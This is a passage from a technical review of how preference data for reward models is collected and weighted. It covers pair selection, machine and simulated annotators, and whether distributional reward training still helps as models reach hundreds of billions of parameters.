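Developers can also try to pick the comparisons that will teach the model most. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, using direct preference optimization on Llama 3 8B. Their model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs. They labelled only the pair whose responses the model itself scored most nearly equal, on the theory that it would learn most from the comparison it was least certain about.

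Choosing the pair with the smallest gap worked better than choosing a pair at random, and choosing the pair with the largest gap worked worse. The model's own ranking matched the label for 55% of the closest pairs and 63% of the most distant ones, so it had more left to learn from the close pairs. When Yang and colleagues ranked 20,000 pairs by gap, training without the 5,000 with the largest gaps gave a better model than training on all of them. They also got better results by spending more of the budget in early rounds of training than in later ones.

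However, the labels came from another reward model, PairRM, which always gives the same pair the same label. People are least consistent on close pairs, so the advantage of choosing them could shrink or disappear with human labels.

Zhang and colleagues found that close scores are also a poor way to find contested comparisons. Flagging comparisons with their distributional reward model instead would cut the cost of finding each contested one by about 40% compared with random selection. That makes the model worth using to choose which comparisons get extra votes, although its flags are far from precise.

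Any selection of this kind distorts the sample. If contested comparisons are four times as likely to enter the dataset as others, the raw data will exaggerate how much people disagree. The developer can correct for this by giving each contested comparison a quarter of the weight of the others, but only if the developer recorded the selection rule and every comparison had some chance of being chosen.

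### Combining a few votes with a prediction

Once a model has learned from a small overlapping set, its predictions can fill in for missing votes elsewhere. A simple way to combine them is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k q + n\bar{v}}{k + n},$$

where $q$ is the predicted vote share and $k$ is the number of votes the prediction is worth. Suppose the model predicts 70% for A, its predictions are worth four votes, and only one of four annotators chooses A. The estimate is then 47.5%, between the prediction and the 25% vote share. The overlapping set determines $k$: the further true vote shares tend to be from the predictions, the smaller it should be. A prediction worth four votes would save a good deal of money, but a useless one would only pull every estimate towards the wrong number.

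The same idea applies to people. Five votes are little evidence of someone's tastes, but a model can also use the votes of similar users, as CoPL does.

Language models might also predict disagreement without any training on votes (the next section covers how well they do). Liu and colleagues had language models label comparisons as low, medium or high in controversy, and people who checked 500 of the labels accepted 91% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the checkers saw each label before judging it, nobody compared the labels with real votes, and 74% of all pairs were labelled low, so a model could score well by nearly always answering "low". The Skywork team used the labels to send annotators the *least* controversial pairs first, and dropped pairs on which an annotator could see no clear preference. That is sensible for a model that has to pick winners, but a developer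 studying the preference distribution would send the most controversial pairs first and keep those with no clear preference.

### Cheap labels in bulk

Skywork's experience is a warning against choosing millions of machine labels over thousands of human ones, even though GPT-4o judgments cost only a tenth of a cent each. The team collected existing preference data in eight rounds and trained reward models on it in four ways. The table shows the models' average benchmark scores.

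| Treatment of the data | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, with rejected pairs reversed and put back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

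This is not evidence against collecting one human vote per comparison. The team had already moved all the human-labelled pairs into the earlier rounds, so the labels on the 12 million came from models or other automatic methods. The argument for single votes assumes each vote is a fair draw from the population, and more labels cannot correct a bias they all share.

The care taken over each judgment also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Written guidance for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. Money might therefore be better spent on slower judgments than on a larger number of judgments, at least for questions with a checkable answer. The benchmarks mostly score models on choosing a single winner, so they can't show whether slower judgments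 also help a model represent disagreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict instructions may miss minority preferences.

They also give an example of how to divide $50,000. Half pays for 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the other half for 500,000 labels at $0.05 each from language models given human examples. The plan also includes several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each, but the first two items already use the whole budget. Time could be an even tighter limit, since 50,000 human labels would take a team of Skywork's size between 17 and 25 weeks.

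### Simulated annotators

A language model can also play many people, which should bring back some of the variety that a single AI judge lacks. PERSONA, by Castricato and colleagues, contains 317,200 pairs of responses for its invented characters. Human judgments on that many pairs would cost about $210,000 at $0.67 each.

GPT-4 wrote an answer to each prompt, then rewrote it to suit a particular character. The dataset records the rewritten answer as that character's choice, but this preference was assumed. When GPT-4 later judged the pairs in character, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. About 80 characters share each training prompt, but each has a different rewritten answer, so the data don't show how the characters would split over the same pair of responses.

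In a small human check, 80 people imitated 20 of the characters and answered ten questions each. GPT-4 agreed with them at a kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Because these people were also playing a part, the result provides little evidence about whether a real population contains such characters in those proportions.

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) fit the proportions to real data. They prompt a language model to play many varied characters and have each one answer a survey. They then choose and weight a small set of characters so that their combined answers match the public's on some of the questions. On the remaining questions of 14 American surveys, the mean squared error was 0.014, and each survey cost about $0.80.

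If that error is per answer option, the typical gap is 12 percentage points, about the same as the sampling error from asking 18 random people a question that divides the public evenly. That is impressive for the price, but while asking 1,000 people instead of 18 would almost eliminate the sampling error, adding more simulated characters will not remove a mistake that the underlying language model makes in all of them. The method also needs real answers from the population to set the weights, and it has been tested on survey questions, where people choose from a few fixed options. To use it for chatbot responses, a developer would first have to collect overlapping human votes on a sample of comparisons, fit the weights to some of them, and test the predictions on the rest.

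## Whether the benefits hold for very large models

Most studies of distributional training used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while some open models now have several hundred billion. A larger model might predict from the text alone where people will disagree, which would make it less useful to collect several votes per comparison. The advantage of training on vote shares or reward distributions over single labels might also grow or shrink with model size. Even if a large reward model represents disagreement better, that improvement might not carry over to the policy trained with it.

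Researchers have tested how well models predict disagreement at sizes up to 671 billion parameters. Comparisons of training methods stop far short of that.

### Predicting disagreement without seeing votes

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received an item with the annotators' original guidelines and estimated what percentage of annotators would give the item a positive label. Of the five datasets, one covers hate speech, three cover emotions in online posts, and one, HelpSteer2, covers chatbot responses.

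The researchers used 1,000 random items from each dataset and a separate set of 200 contested items, on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. For 30 combinations of dataset and prompting method, they checked whether results improved with the logarithm of model size.

| What the models predicted | Combinations in which larger models did better |
|---|---|
| The majority label, random items | 86.7% |
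| Which random items had the most divided votes | 73.3% |
| The vote share, random items | 70.0% |
| The vote share, contested items | 56.7% |

If size made no difference, about half the combinations would show an improvement by chance. Size therefore clearly helped models predict the majority label but barely helped them predict the vote share on contested items.

In all six combinations on HelpSteer2, larger models were better at identifying which comparisons divided annotators. But in five of the six, they were worse at estimating the vote share on the contested comparisons, although two of those five trends were practically flat. Even the best model's predictions of how divided the votes would be had a correlation of only 0.23 with the real votes. This is partly because a handful of votes gives only a rough measure of how divided people are.

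The test on contested items mainly rewards predictions close to 50%. The minority's share always lies between a third and a half, so a model that predicted 50% every time would never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points. Averaged over the five sizes, the language models' errors exceeded 17 points on every dataset and were between 20 and 29 points on HelpSteer2. Their predictions were too far from 50%, and making the models larger did not reliably correct this.

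Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller language models on thousands of items with repeated human labels. On contested HelpSteer2 comparisons, these had errors of 9 and 11 points, lower than any of the large models' errors. However, their predictions of which random comparisons would divide people barely correlated with the real votes (0.003 and 0.020). They had probably just learned to answer close to 50% on every comparison.

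The results on hate speech and emotions are better evidence for collecting repeated labels. On all four datasets, the better of the two small models identified the items people disagreed on more accurately than the best large model. On hate speech, for example, the correlation was 0.55 for the small model and 0.46 for the large one. A few thousand items with several human labels each therefore helped more than a large increase in model size, at least for those tasks.

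### Reasoning models and instruction tuning

Developers have improved recent models partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues compared these reasoning models with conversational models built from the same base models. On contested items, the reasoning models estimated vote shares better in only 9 of 50 comparisons.

Reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. When told to reason step by step, the conversational models gave better estimates on contested items in 70% of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer brought no reliable gain.

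The researchers also read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its conversational counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines, as if all annotators would apply them the same way, while the conversational model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may make this more likely. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently. However, a model that is better at mathematics is not necessarily better at predicting disagreement.

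Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, covered a wider range of questions. They asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. In simplified form, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction, $U$ an even spread over all the options, and TVD the total variation distance. If people split 70 to 30 and a model predicts 62 to 38, its error is 0.08, while the even spread has an error of 0.20. The model scores 60.

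Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter version scored −12, worse than predicting an even spread, while the 32-billion version scored 24 and the 72-billion version 28. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.

But instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, counteracted the gains from size on the most divided questions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 raw models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement increased, reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. For a question with two options, this is a split of about 76 to 24.

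Some of this effect may come from differences in measurement, because the researchers read the raw models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the tuned models to write percentages. The questions also did not involve choosing between chatbot responses. Still, the pattern fits the way policy training amplifies majorities, and it suggests that a large model can lose some of its ability to predict disagreement before it reaches users.

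Increasing a model's size may also improve its knowledge more than its match with human preferences. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that larger models were more often correct on factual questions, but on ProtoQA, a dataset purely about preferences, they agreed with the most common human answer about as often as smaller models did.

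### Different sizes, different populations

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found that models of neighbouring sizes often give dissimilar predictions. We might expect similar predictions if larger models were steadily getting closer to the true distribution of human preferences. Their models received a description of a traveller and assigned probabilities to 300 American airports as destinations. The main comparison used Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and 20 invented travellers, who differed in age and education.

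The 70- and 405-billion-parameter models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the travellers, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models for 5%. With so few travellers, the true rate for the larger pair could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Yet each model's most likely destinations stabilised after a few repetitions of the same prompt, so a developer who checked only for consistency would not notice a problem.

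Changing the traveller's age shifted the predictions about as much as moving from 70 to 405 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did not compare the predictions with real people's choices, so the largest model may have been the most accurate. Still, a developer who uses a language model to simulate annotators cannot assume that a model of another size will simulate the same population.

### Fifteen million forum votes

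Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained much larger reward models than the distributional studies did. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and counted the answer with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) as the winner of each pair. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other data.

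| Kind of test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer with a planted error | Loss fell steadily with more data at every size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution to a maths problem | No improvement with data at 1.5B, mixed at 7B, steady at 72B |
| Subjective | Predicting which response people or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose, with little difference between 7B and 72B |

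Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains the subjective results. Early in training, their model was right about 82% of pairs in which forum users preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose during training, so the model came to rely less on length. If the people in a test like long answers, a model that pays less attention to length may predict their choices less well.

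To check this, the researchers combined each model's scores with measures of length and formatting, choosing the weights that best fit the test set's preferences. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion one on the human preferences, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Style therefore seems to have hidden some of the benefit of size.

It does not explain why more training data failed to help, even after the correction. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines. Wang and colleagues suggest that forum users may differ from the test annotators in other tastes too.

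Another possible cause is disagreement among the people in the test set. Suppose 65% of people prefer the more popular response in every comparison. Even a perfect model could then predict only 65% of individual votes correctly, and its average loss could not fall below 0.65, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each response a 50% chance. With such a small gap, almost any reward model would soon seem to stop improving.

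The accuracy figures are consistent with such a ceiling. The researchers also trained ordinary reward models, without the forum data, on three standard preference datasets. Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points, to at most 68%, on votes from Arena, the chatbot comparison website. It raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points on pairs of answers to general knowledge questions in which one answer was correct. The Arena result could mean that large models have nearly reached the limit set by disagreement between voters, or that they still fail to predict some predictable tastes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by collecting several votes on each test comparison.

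The forum data did make later training on human preferences more efficient. The table shows results for the 72-billion-parameter model after training on the roughly 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 or on about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI.

| Training | Accuracy on Arena votes | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| 100,000 pairs | 65.1% | 72.4% |
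| Forum votes, then 7,000 pairs | 66.7% | 75.0% |

A developer with a large model pretrained on forum votes may therefore need fewer human comparisons, and could spend some of the savings on collecting more votes per comparison. But the two preference datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the table doesn't show exactly how many comparisons the pretraining replaces.

WorldPM does not test distributional training, because the researchers reduced the forum votes to a single winner. An answer with 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes has the same net score as one with 5 upvotes and no downvotes, though the first is far more divisive. With separate upvote and downvote counts, researchers could train a distributional reward model on millions of answers. They would have to allow for early answers getting more attention and for forum users not all voting on the same answers.

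### The sizes tested so far

The table lists the sizes used to test the main methods in earlier sections, in billions of parameters (B).

| Study | Method | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward distributions with ties and strength of preference | 8B reward models |
| *Diffusion Reward Models* | Reward distributions of any shape | 8B reward models, 8B policy |
| Fang and colleagues | Reward distributions with anchors | 1B, 3B and 8B reward models, 1B policy |
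| Halpern and colleagues | Ensembles of reward functions | 8B reward models |
| Xiao and colleagues | Preference matching | 1.3B and 7B policies |
| Slocum and colleagues | Separate weights for variety and drift | 7B policy |
| Imai and colleagues | MixDPO | 1B and 2.8B policies |
| Jo | Training on survey shares | 1B policy |
| Zhang and colleagues at Meta | More varied candidate responses | 8B and 70B policies |

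Only the Meta study trained a model with 70 billion parameters, and it trained each policy to follow a single preference rather than to represent how a population's preferences are divided.

There appears to be no published direct comparison of distributional and single-score reward models at 70 billion parameters or more, although companies may have run such tests privately. Zhang and colleagues tested ready-made single-score models of 27 and 70 billion parameters, and these failed to recognise split votes. Size alone had not solved the problem in those models, but the tests don't show how much distributional training would have helped them.

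### Does the advantage change with size?

Some weaknesses of giving each response a single score should persist at any model size, because no set of single scores can fit certain patterns of votes on divisive responses. A larger model's scores should also follow the Borda count more closely, because the model is less limited in the scores it can give each response.

Model size could matter more for learning from one vote per comparison, because this depends on generalizing across similar comparisons. A large model might generalize so well that soft labels based on several votes add little. Reward distributions could still help with patterns that single scores cannot fit.

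Fang and colleagues ran a small comparison across model sizes. They trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels from MultiPref, and mean-and-variance models on the same votes without anchors.

| Size | Test | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | +1.5 points |
| 8B | RewardBench | 72.6% | 78.3% | +5.7 points |
| 3B | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | −1.6 points |
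| 8B | PPE-P | 60.4% | 60.9% | +0.5 points |

The distributional model gained more from the increase in size on both tests, but two sizes and one training dataset are too little to establish a trend. At 3 billion parameters, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels beat both models on RewardBench, with 75.9%. These tests measure how often a model picks the recorded winner, not how well it predicts disagreement.

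*Diffusion Reward Models* includes results for two somewhat larger distributional reward models, each with 27 billion parameters. One of them, QRM, predicts quantiles of the reward and also comes in an 8-billion-parameter version. The larger QRM averaged 60.1 on a set of benchmarks and the smaller one 64.1. They were built from different language models, so the larger model's lower score does not show that its size hurt performance.

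### Does it survive policy training?

The largest policy in the table trained with a distributional reward model has 8 billion parameters. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares it with a policy trained with FsfairX, the single-score reward model whose language-reading component the distributional model reuses. The policy trained with the distributional model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of general chatbot quality, and the FsfairX policy scored 73.6. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, they scored 2.0 and 1.3, respectively.

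These gains are small and concern general quality. By default, the distributional model averages its samples into one score for policy training, so the policy may never have received the information about disagreement. Nobody checked whether the policy served people with minority preferences better. Fang and colleagues varied how the reward distribution was used, but only when selecting among finished responses. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

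There is evidence that a better single-score reward model can improve the policy at larger sizes. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one of which was pretrained on forum votes. Pretraining the reward model raised the policy's score for creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1 and for code from 56.6 to 64.5. An improved distributional reward model might be equally useful, but only if the training objective preserves what the reward model has learned about disagreement. With the usual penalty, a 60 to 40 preference becomes a 98 to 2 split, and the formula for this change does not include the size of the policy.

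The amount of preference data also limits how far policy training can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who also developed the sign estimator, prove that in a simplified model the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

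In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human annotators. Reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from $M$ of its choices, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, then picked the response they scored highest from up to 8,192. At all three sizes, the highest true reward they reached rose roughly with the square root of $\ln M$.

On that curve, cutting the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 60,000 would lose about 23% of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. This is roughly the loss from collecting five votes per comparison instead of one with the same total number of votes, before counting any benefit from the extra votes per comparison. But all the labels came from one artificial judge, so they reflect no disagreement between people, and the researchers trained no policies. The study therefore cannot show whether distributional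 training becomes more or less useful as models get larger.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would extend the MultiPref experiment suggested earlier to one family of language models at, say, 1, 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters. At each size, researchers would train four reward models with the same total number of human judgments:

- a Bradley–Terry model with one vote on each of many comparisons
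- a Bradley–Terry model with majority labels from several votes on fewer comparisons
- a Bradley–Terry model with soft labels from those same votes
- a distributional model trained on the same votes, including ties and strength of preference.

Comparing one vote with several would show whether overlapping votes are worth their cost. The other comparisons would show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the vote shares and how much from using a distribution.

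The test set would need many votes per comparison. Collecting 20 votes on each of 2,000 comparisons would take 40,000 judgments and cost between $4,000 and $28,000 at the prices Liu and colleagues estimated. Using 2,000 comparisons, four times as many as Zhang and colleagues used to test their detector, would roughly halve the uncertainty in the detector's AUROC.

Whether the benefits hold depends on the gap between the methods' errors at each model size. Suppose the error in predicted vote shares at 8 billion parameters is 0.06 with single votes and 0.04 with a distributional model. If the errors at 400 billion are 0.03 and 0.01, both methods have improved and the advantage is still 0.02. If both errors are 0.02, the large model predicts vote shares just as well with single votes.

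Researchers could start with a test that needs less compute. *Diffusion Reward Models* keeps its language model fixed, computes the model's internal representation of each response once, and trains only a small component that turns this representation into rewards. Doing the same with a 400-billion-parameter model would avoid retraining it for every method. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because full training might make information about disagreement more accessible than it is in the fixed representation.

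Finally, the researchers would train policies of each size on the four reward models, keeping the policies' drift from the starting model equal. People with known preferences would then judge the policies' answers to new prompts. If 60% want a brief answer to a prompt and 40% want a detailed one, the researchers would measure each group's satisfaction as well as the average. They should do this both for policies trained with the standard objective and for policies trained with one designed to preserve variety. Otherwise, a reward model that represents disagreement well could appear useless only because policy training had removed the variety from the answers.
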